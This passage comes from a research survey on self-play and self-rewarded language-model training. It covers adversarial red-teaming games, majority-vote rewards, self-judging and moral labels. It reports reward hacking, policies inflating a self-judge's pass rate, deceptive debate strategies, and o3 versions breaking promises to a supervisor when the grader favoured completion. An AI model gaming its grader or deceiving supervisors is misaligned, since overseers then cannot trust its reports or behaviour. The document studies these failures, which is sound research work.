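3. But the defender could refuse everything and earn at least 0. It would gain by switching, so the game was not at equilibrium.

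The theorem covers even prompts that the attacker never sends in practice, but it assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and does not show that it will. A lack of variety in the attacker can hide the failure to reach one. If the attacker has narrowed to one tactic and the defender resists it, training may look settled while other prompts still work. This is not an equilibrium, because the attacker could do better by switching to one of those prompts.

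"Safe" also means safe according to the classifier. Liu and colleagues checked for overfitting to it by training with a different classifier and by testing with separate judges and with benchmarks that have predefined labels. The improvements largely held up, so they are unlikely to come only from exploiting one classifier. The theorem does not protect against errors that the classifier makes consistently.

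The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but language models sample their answers. For a defender that samples, the same argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. If safe answers earn 1, up to half the answers could still be unsafe.

The other gap is between the theorem and the system that Liu and colleagues trained. They interpret the system's extra rewards as constraints, including one that the defender must not refuse harmless requests, and state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But step 3 of the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this constraint rules out. A repaired proof would need a permitted defender that is safe on every prompt, and whether one exists is close to the question the theorem is supposed to answer. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for Self-RedTeam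 than the theorem.

### AdvGame: separate models and a comparing judge

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue against using one model as both attacker and defender. They consider a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted to be already unsafe as a defender. Shared weights might also make the attacker refuse to attack, or make its attacks less varied and less difficult. Their system, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

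In each round, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender writes two answers to each, forming a small tree. A judge picks the better answer to each version, and these pairs of answers train the defender. The judge then compares the two versions using the defender's better answer to each, and this pair of versions trains the attacker.

AdvGame rewards the attacker when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. If the players' goals were exact opposites, the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to prompts from two test sets.

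| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame with GRPO and numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| AdvGame with DPO, full system | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No averaging of past weights | 19.9% | 49.5% |

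The full AdvGame system did far better than Self-RedTeam, but it also used a larger judge and much more computing power, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights. The GRPO version is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, and its advantage is smaller. Paulus and colleagues claim that sharing weights reduces the variety of attacks, but they didn't test this by measuring variety. A cleaner test would train AdvGame once with shared weights and once with separate weights, then count the tactics each attacker uses.

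The last three rows are more informative because each changes one part of the full system. Training the attacker helped, but less than either of the other two features. In the full system, the replies used for training come from a moving average of each model's recent weights instead of its latest version, and removing this averaging hurt performance most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the averaging prevents the players from overfitting to each other's most recent changes. The result gives some support to using past versions as opponents, though an average of recent weights is a single opponent, not a collection of old ones that behave differently.

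AdvGame made its Llama defender safer, but also less likely to comply with harmless requests that look suspicious. The defender complied with only 69.9 percent of such requests in WildJailbreak, down from 98.8 percent for the original model.

### Keeping the branches different

The simplest remedy is to prompt the model for variety. Verbalized sampling, a prompting method from 2025, asks the model for several replies, each with an estimated probability, and then draws from that list. It aims to recover replies that the model can still produce but rarely does when asked for only one. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. With a limit of 100 answers, verbalized sampling covered 89.3 percent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.6 percent with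 GPT-4o, while the plain request covered 92.4 and 92.8 percent. Most of the benefit may therefore come from requesting a list, since each answer can avoid repeating earlier ones. A conversation tree could use the listed replies as siblings, but they would no longer be independent samples of the policy's output when prompted for a single reply.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the replies' embeddings, roughly the number of independent directions in which they spread, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. Among the replies that the labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent. However, the share of replies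 it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so the number of ideas is uncertain. Relying on embeddings alone is clearly risky, since the wording became much more varied while the substance changed perhaps only a little.

Private reasoning lets a model vary its plan before it writes. The Self-RedTeam ablation is evidence that this makes attacks more varied, but the effect on the defender was mixed.

Another approach protects unusual strategies from competition with common ones. Quality-diversity algorithms divide candidates into categories and select the best within each, so the best emotional appeal survives even if every logical argument beats it. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied this to debates about short stories. Their system, DebateQD, evolves written instructions for the debaters without changing the model's weights.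 It starts with 35 instructions in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters use the instructions against each other, the system removes the weaker half of each family, and a language model writes variations on the rest.

The average distance between the embeddings of the evolved instructions was 0.366, compared with 0.296 for instructions that a model wrote from examples without any competition. The evolved instructions also won more debates, with an average Elo rating (excluding the family of deliberately bad strategies) of 544, compared with 412. Selection usually reduces variety, so an increase in both is encouraging. However, Reedi and colleagues didn't run the same evolution without families, so the experiment can't show that the families preserved the variety. They also measured the variety of the instructions, and two debaters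 with different instructions may still make the same argument.

Preserving variety isn't always desirable. In one run, deceptive strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations. A developer who trains on every family of strategies would preserve the deceptive ones too. Reedi and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for persuasion alone can encourage deception.

*PRISM* mentions several reinforcement learning methods that reward variety directly, by giving more credit to rare outcomes or to replies that differ in meaning from the others. A policy can earn such a bonus by being strange, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful replies. It recommends tracking the entropy of the replies, the share of distinct word sequences and the spread of the rewards during training. For a conversation tree, the spread of rewards among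 siblings is the most relevant, because replies that differ in wording but earn the same score produce no comparison. This spread still needs to be checked against repeated verdicts, since a noisy judge can give different scores to identical replies.

A tree can also branch by meaning. The system would sample more replies than it needs, group those that express the same idea, and run simulations from only one reply in each group. In the loan example, ten ways of recommending immediate repayment would become one branch, which leaves compute for a reply that asks about fees. It is hard to decide which replies express the same idea. Grouping them by embeddings, which SCOPE uses to represent conversations, would take little compute. But many pairs with different ideas have a similarity above 0.8, so treating all such pairs as duplicates would discard real alternatives. Labeling replies with a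 language model is slower but better at separating different ideas. Even so, the model could group a reply that adds a crucial condition, such as "unless there is a fee", with the advice it corrects.

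## Whether the signal tracks truth or agreement among models

When sibling replies in a conversation tree agree, there is nothing to compare, but some methods use agreement itself as the reward. They have a model answer a question several times, treat the most common answer as correct, and train the model towards it. This requires no judge or answer key, but it works only if agreement is evidence of truth.

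### When agreement is evidence

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority deserves more trust than its members. If $n$ voters, an odd number, are each right with probability $p$ and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

The table applies this to five voters and a yes-or-no question.

| Errors | Each voter right | Majority right |
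|---|---|---|
| Independent | 70% | 84% |
| Shared on half the questions, independent on the rest | 70% | 77% |
| Fully shared | 70% | 70% |
| Independent, on a harder question | 40% | 32% |

If a model's answers behaved like the voters in the top row, its majority answer would be a better label than a single answer. Shared errors remove this benefit, as they do for juries of debate judges. Voting makes the labels worse when each answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

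Majority voting can reduce accuracy even when voters are right more than half the time on average. Suppose each voter is right 85 percent of the time on two thirds of the questions and 40 percent of the time on the rest, which averages 70 percent. A majority of five is then right 75 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent if each voter were right 70 percent of the time on every question. A very large panel would get nearly all the easier questions right and nearly all the harder ones wrong, for a total of 67 percent, which is worse than a single voter.

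Agreement between models is stronger evidence that an answer is right when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose two independent solvers are each right 40 percent of the time on a mathematics problem, and their errors are spread evenly over 60 wrong answers. They agree on the right answer 16 percent of the time and on a wrong one 0.6 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are right 96 percent of the time. That falls to 64 percent if one common mistake accounts for 30 percent of all answers, and to 31 percent on a yes-or-no question with the same accuracy. Voting is therefore most likely to work in mathematics, where most of the experiments took place.

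### MACA: learning from the majority in a debate

The strongest positive case comes from *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025). "Debate" here means a cooperative discussion, without the opposed sides and judge of earlier sections. In the paper's method, MACA, three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The most common final answer counts as correct. One version trains on preference pairs, in which replies that reach that answer are preferred over replies that don't. Another uses GRPO, with a reward of 1 for matching the majority and 0 otherwise.

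Samanta and colleagues trained four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 1,500 questions per benchmark. The table shows the results for Llama-8B with DPO, the method that worked best for that model. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MathQA is multiple choice.

| Benchmark | One answer, before | One answer, after | Debate majority, before | Debate majority, after |
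|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 22.9% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 59.7% |
| GSM8K | 57.9% | 77.4% | 74.0% | 81.9% |
| MathQA | 29.7% | 51.2% | 44.6% | 69.3% |

Training on majority-vote labels worked about as well as training on true answers. With GRPO, Llama-8B's debates reached 44.8 percent on MATH with majority labels and 48.6 percent with true answers. On GSM8K, they reached 84.2 percent with majority labels and 83.2 percent with true answers. Discussion also seemed to improve the labels. In a separate comparison, DPO on votes taken before any discussion raised the same model's single-answer score on MATH by 3.7 points, while DPO on the debates raised it by 17.1 points.

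Part of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers. Samanta and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, and training cut the share of Qwen-2B's GSM8K replies with no readable answer from 13.8 to 0.6 percent. The same model's score on GPQA, a science test it had not trained on, rose from 0.5 to 16.8 percent, still below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persist without the token limit and attribute most of them to better reasoning. The gains on MATH are too large to dismiss, but the headline figures probably overstate what the models learned about mathematics.

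They also warn that the method needs a model competent enough to produce a meaningful majority, and that it may amplify the model's biases. If a model usually gets a question wrong, it will receive the wrong label, and no step in the method can reveal the error.

### Debate compared with plain voting

It is less clear that discussion adds much when no model is trained on it. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) had five copies of a model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote on their initial answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion.

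| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Plain voting beat this form of debate on average, but with Qwen its lead came from the simple arithmetic benchmark, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73 percent. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when the arithmetic benchmark was excluded.

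Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of belief. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, chooses answers with probability proportional to those weights, and adds one to an answer's weight whenever a peer gives it. Suppose an agent has weights of 7 for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so it is right 70 percent of the time. If it receives five answers from agents like itself, 3.5 will be right on average, which brings the right answer's weight to 10.5 out of 15, still 70 percent. A round with five right answers would raise its belief in the right answer to 80 percent, and a round with only two would lower it to 60. Beliefs change from round to round, but on average they don't move towards the truth. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

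The theorem follows from the assumption that agents count answers and ignore reasons. If correct arguments persuade more often than wrong ones, beliefs drift towards the truth, but whether they do is the point in dispute. The experiments suggest that the drift is small for these models. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) also found that standard debate had no significant effect on the accuracy of Qwen's majority answers, with changes of 0.4 and 0.0 percentage points on two datasets. Samanta and colleagues may have done better because they trained their models to use what their peers wrote.

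Average accuracy can stay the same even when some groups become much more accurate and others much less. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu studied groups of models that revised their answers after seeing their peers' answers. Groups that started mostly right became almost entirely right, and groups that started mostly wrong settled on a confident wrong answer. Their final accuracies on TruthfulQA were 71 to 100 percent and 0 to 32 percent, respectively. The tipping point was a starting accuracy of roughly 36 to 39 percent. Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference. Groups that mixed different models scored 60 to 66 percent, below the 71 to 77 percent of their best member, and majorities usually outvoted a correct minority. Carro and colleagues saw similar conformity in their panels of identical judges.

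Hu points out that a revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful revisions and keeps useful ones would have to know whether the model was right to begin with. For example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that heat moves from a hand to an ice cube, then switched when three peers said the reverse. A filter able to catch this switch could also have answered the question. Hu measured how well confidence scores and internal activations separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best signals reached 0.64 to 0.89, while a simulation suggested that preventing the collapse would take about 0.96.

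In the tests of individual revisions, peers shared only their votes and sometimes their confidence, so those tests measure social pressure rather than persuasion by argument. The groups were small, mostly from one model family, and answered only multiple-choice questions. The result is still a serious concern for anyone who uses unanimity as a sign of quality, because discussion can produce unanimity on questions where most of the initial answers were wrong.

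### What happens when training on votes continues

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used plain votes as the reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the most common answer served as the label. Each answer that matched it earned a reward of 1. The labels changed during training because every update to the model produced new votes.

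In early results, training on two sets of competition problems roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems and matched training with true answers. On a larger and harder set, DAPO, accuracy at first rose at the same rate as with true answers and peaked after 400 to 600 steps. Then it collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This is reward hacking even without a separate judge, because 32 identical answers always agree and so earn the maximum reward.

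He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards that depend only on a model's own outputs, including measures of confidence. Tuning the settings changed when the collapse came, but hardly ever prevented it. Their analysis starts from the share $p$ of a model's answers that match its majority. With a reward of 1 for matching and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy, the best new policy has

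$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three full updates raise the most common answer's share from 40 percent to 64, then 83, then 93 percent. Real updates are smaller but move the share in the same direction. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is correct, so if the most common answer stays the same, the model ends up giving only that answer, even if it's wrong. When He and colleagues used a confidence reward to train a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, its top answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them, and on the other 22 the model just became more certain.

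He and colleagues suggest that performance on new problems rises at first because a model's confidence often goes with correctness, so sharpening its preferences helps on average. But when they trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong, accuracy on a separate competition test still improved. Early gains therefore don't show that the labels were correct. The same caution applies to MACA, which ran for a much shorter time than the experiments that collapsed.

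The starting model also matters. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that majority rewards produced lasting gains only for models with specialised mathematical pretraining. A general Qwen model improved on science questions but collapsed after about 500 steps. Llama benefited only after the researchers trained it on worked reasoning.

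Wrong labels are probably not the main cause of the collapse. Rahman and colleagues found that replacing up to 30 percent of the true answers with the model's own most common mistake did little harm in most settings. But those labels stayed fixed, so the model couldn't increase its reward just by making all its answers identical, as it can when its current votes define the reward. Shafayat and colleagues tested this by taking all the votes from the original model before training. Performance was about as good as with changing labels, and training stayed stable.

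They also delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key. He and colleagues found that training on 128 problems or fewer avoided collapse, whereas 512 or more caused it, perhaps because a small set changes the model less. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* instead estimates the reward from an ensemble of models, so that one model's confident mistake doesn't immediately become the label it trains on. These methods slow the collapse or stabilise training, but none can correct a confident error that the voters share.

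### Errors that different models share

An ensemble helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) collected 25 answers per question from each of five models, which came from three families and had 4 to 235 billion parameters. The questions covered common sense, facts, forecasts and difficult academic topics. They combined the answers by majority vote, by confidence and by three other rules. No rule consistently beat a single answer, even with 125 votes per question.

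One of the rules selects the answer that is more popular than people expect. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 80 percent of a crowd might wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong, so the crowd as a whole might predict that 92 percent will say yes. "No" is then more popular than predicted, so the rule selects it. This requires a minority that knows the truth and anticipates the majority's error, which was rare among language models. On the hardest questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80 percent of the time. The models were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at telling which answer was true.

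The hardest set was 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was built by discarding questions that leading models could answer. That helps explain why some models got only about 10 percent of them right. On BoolQ, a set of factual questions, voting raised one model's score from 74 to 80 percent and barely changed the others' scores. These results roughly match what the jury arithmetic predicts when voters share most of their errors. Yes-or-no questions also have only one wrong answer, so wrong votes can't be split among several. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found shared errors in mathematics too. On 53 percent of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer.

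To see whether shared knowledge was responsible, they gave the models 10,000 random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so a shared preference for B can't explain the agreement. The models must have reacted to the same features of the strings. For instance, they may have picked a letter that appeared in the text, which would be a shared habit rather than a shared false belief. The test shows that models from different companies aren't independent voters, but it provides little evidence about how often they share a particular misconception.

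### An audit with hidden answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the more common arrangement in which a model judges its own answers, whereas the voting experiments have no judge. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics problems and judged whether each was correct. Zhou formed preference pairs from the accepted and rejected answers, used them for DPO, and ran the process twice. Zhou kept the true answers for a separate test of 1,319 problems hidden from both the policy and the judge.

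The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. A developer without the hidden answers would have thought the model was becoming almost perfect. The pass rate wasn't inflated when Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, so the reward caused the problem, not DPO.

The size of the gap has a simple limit. If $a$ is accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

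$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

With an accuracy of 0.2, the gap can't exceed 0.8, and Zhou measured 0.735. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a fixed format with its usual reasoning turned off, which left many errors for the judge to accept. When the policy could reason at length, its accuracy started at 0.84 and the gap was 0.09. The headline figures therefore come from a model working well beyond its ability, which is also when developers most want supervision to be reliable.

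Other judges also accepted the policy's wrong answers, so a model's preference for its own writing does not fully explain the effect. Gemma-3-12B accepted 76 percent of them before training and 92 percent afterwards. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, in which all three had to accept an answer, passed 55 percent of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65 percent over three runs. When the policy was trained against such a panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41 to 73 percent, and that of a larger judge not used in training rose from 56 to 85 percent.

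Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1.2 percent. When it was only told to recompute the solution, it accepted 71.9 percent. A judge that first answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate.

This remedy suits a judge that can solve the problems itself, and here the judge could solve 93 percent of them. Debate is meant for the opposite case, in which the judge knows less than the policy. On programming problems, the same instruction made a judge with 1.7 billion parameters slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly. It prevented false rewards but did not make the policy better at mathematics. Even training on the true answers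 raised accuracy by only three points in this short experiment, so flat accuracy alone is weak evidence against the self-judged reward, and the inflated pass rate is the more important finding.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, and the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs. A larger model showed much the same problem in Kenton and colleagues' baseline without a critic, where reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

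### What a model may learn about its grader

A model rewarded for satisfying a judge might learn the quality the judge is supposed to measure, or it might learn to work out what the judge rewards. The two look identical as long as the judge rewards that quality. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed the two. Putting these claims in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models often recognised such statements as a test.

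Højmark and colleagues then gave the models, versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning and without safety training, a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. Across 14 coding tests, the models also generally became more inclined to follow the grader's preferences during training, while how they weighed other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other changed little.

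The o3 training run used neither self-play nor majority votes, so applying the result to them is an inference, though a reasonable one. A model is well placed to predict how a panel of its own copies will grade, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict each other's answers more easily than the truth. Learning to say what the panel will say could therefore be easier than learning the task itself. A model with that habit might behave well under a good judge but badly under a poor one or when it expects no judge. The late o3 version was honest in 91 percent of cases when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so a test under that condition alone would have made it look reliable.

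### What can anchor the signal

An anchor is evidence from outside the models that can show they are wrong. The best anchor is a program that checks the result. Its output doesn't depend on how persuasive the policy becomes, though the policy can still exploit gaps in what the program tests. When a program can't check a whole answer, it may still be able to check parts of it, such as a sum, a quotation or a date. Checking debaters' quotations this way gave judges evidence they could rely on in debates about stories they couldn't see.

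Retrieved evidence extends this to factual questions. Hu recommends it, as do Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, because a document can contain information that no member of the group has, but neither paper tested it. Retrieval ties the signal to truth only if the source is independent of the models and the judge reads it. If a model chooses the documents, it can select those that support its answer, and web pages written by language models would reintroduce the shared errors.

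Human labels on a sample cost more, but fewer are needed than one might expect. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1 percent of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers to decide when to stop training, which led them to stop near the peak on all their other tests. Rahman and colleagues' experiments with wrong answers suggest that the labels needn't be perfect, although those experiments used problems with definite solutions, not human preferences.

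A developer can use a hidden test set to detect failures without using it as a source of reward. With 200 labelled questions, the developer can measure accuracy to within about seven points, which is easily enough to reveal a gap like the one in Zhou's audit. Confirming a two-point advantage, such as debate had over the baseline in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, would take nearly 4,000 independent answers from each model at an accuracy of around 75 percent. The set also becomes less reliable as it is used to make choices. A developer who picks the best of 50 training runs by their scores on it has begun to train on it, so a final comparison needs questions that played no part in any earlier choice.

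### Questions without an answer key

Researchers have no held-out set of true answers to moral dilemmas against which to check models. Among the experiments on voting, the closest to a question of value was a benchmark in Choi and colleagues' study, in which models predicted which of two replies a person had preferred. Qwen matched the human choice 48 percent of the time with one answer, 49 percent with a vote and at most 51 percent after debate, all close to guessing. Even this benchmark's answer key only recorded someone's preference, which needn't have been right.

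Which anchors could work depends partly on what makes a moral answer correct. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever suitable people would accept after careful reasoning, under fair conditions and with the relevant facts. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of reasoning reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. On this view, there is no further moral fact that their agreement could get wrong. This explains why people settle moral questions by exchanging reasons instead of taking measurements, and it gives developers a target they can at least approximate. Its weakness is that deciding who counts as suitable and which conditions are fair already requires moral judgement.

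Moral realists reply that an agreement can be wrong however carefully people reach it. Slavery had thoughtful defenders for centuries, including Aristotle, and its opponents claimed that the consensus had been wrong all along. A constructivist can answer that this consensus excluded the enslaved and so never met the conditions. The realist can then imagine a society where everyone, including the enslaved, accepts slavery after reflection. If slavery would still be wrong there, something other than agreement makes it wrong. But realists must explain how anyone could know this, since they too have only considered judgements to work from.

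Neither constructivism nor realism supports treating agreement among copies of a model as conclusive. For a constructivist, it matters who agrees, and five copies are not a community of people who have to live with the result. For a realist, agreement is evidence only if the voters are right more often than not and err somewhat independently. Without an answer key, nobody can measure how often they are right, and if they are right less than half the time on some question, a larger panel will be wrong more often.

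Some partial checks are still possible, and both camps could accept them. Many moral disagreements depend on facts that can be checked, such as whether the loan in the earlier example carries a fee. A developer can also test whether the verdict stays the same when irrelevant details change, such as the names of the people or the order of the options. A verdict that changes reveals a fault, but a thoroughly selfish judge could also be consistent, so passing this test doesn't prove a verdict right. Cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as cruelty for amusement, can serve as a hidden test. A judge that fails them is unfit, though passing reveals little about how it handles hard cases.

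For the hard cases, the best available standard is probably the judgement of a varied group of people who have heard the arguments, with their disagreement kept in the label. If 60 percent prefer reply A, a soft label of 0.6 shows that the case is close, while a majority label of 1 hides this. If such a group eventually agrees, a constructivist could accept the result as settled, provided the conditions were fair, but a realist would want to keep a record of the minority's reasons and a model that can still give the minority's reply, in case the group was wrong. Rewarding the majority answer makes that reply harder to preserve, because it pushes the probability of every other reply towards zero.
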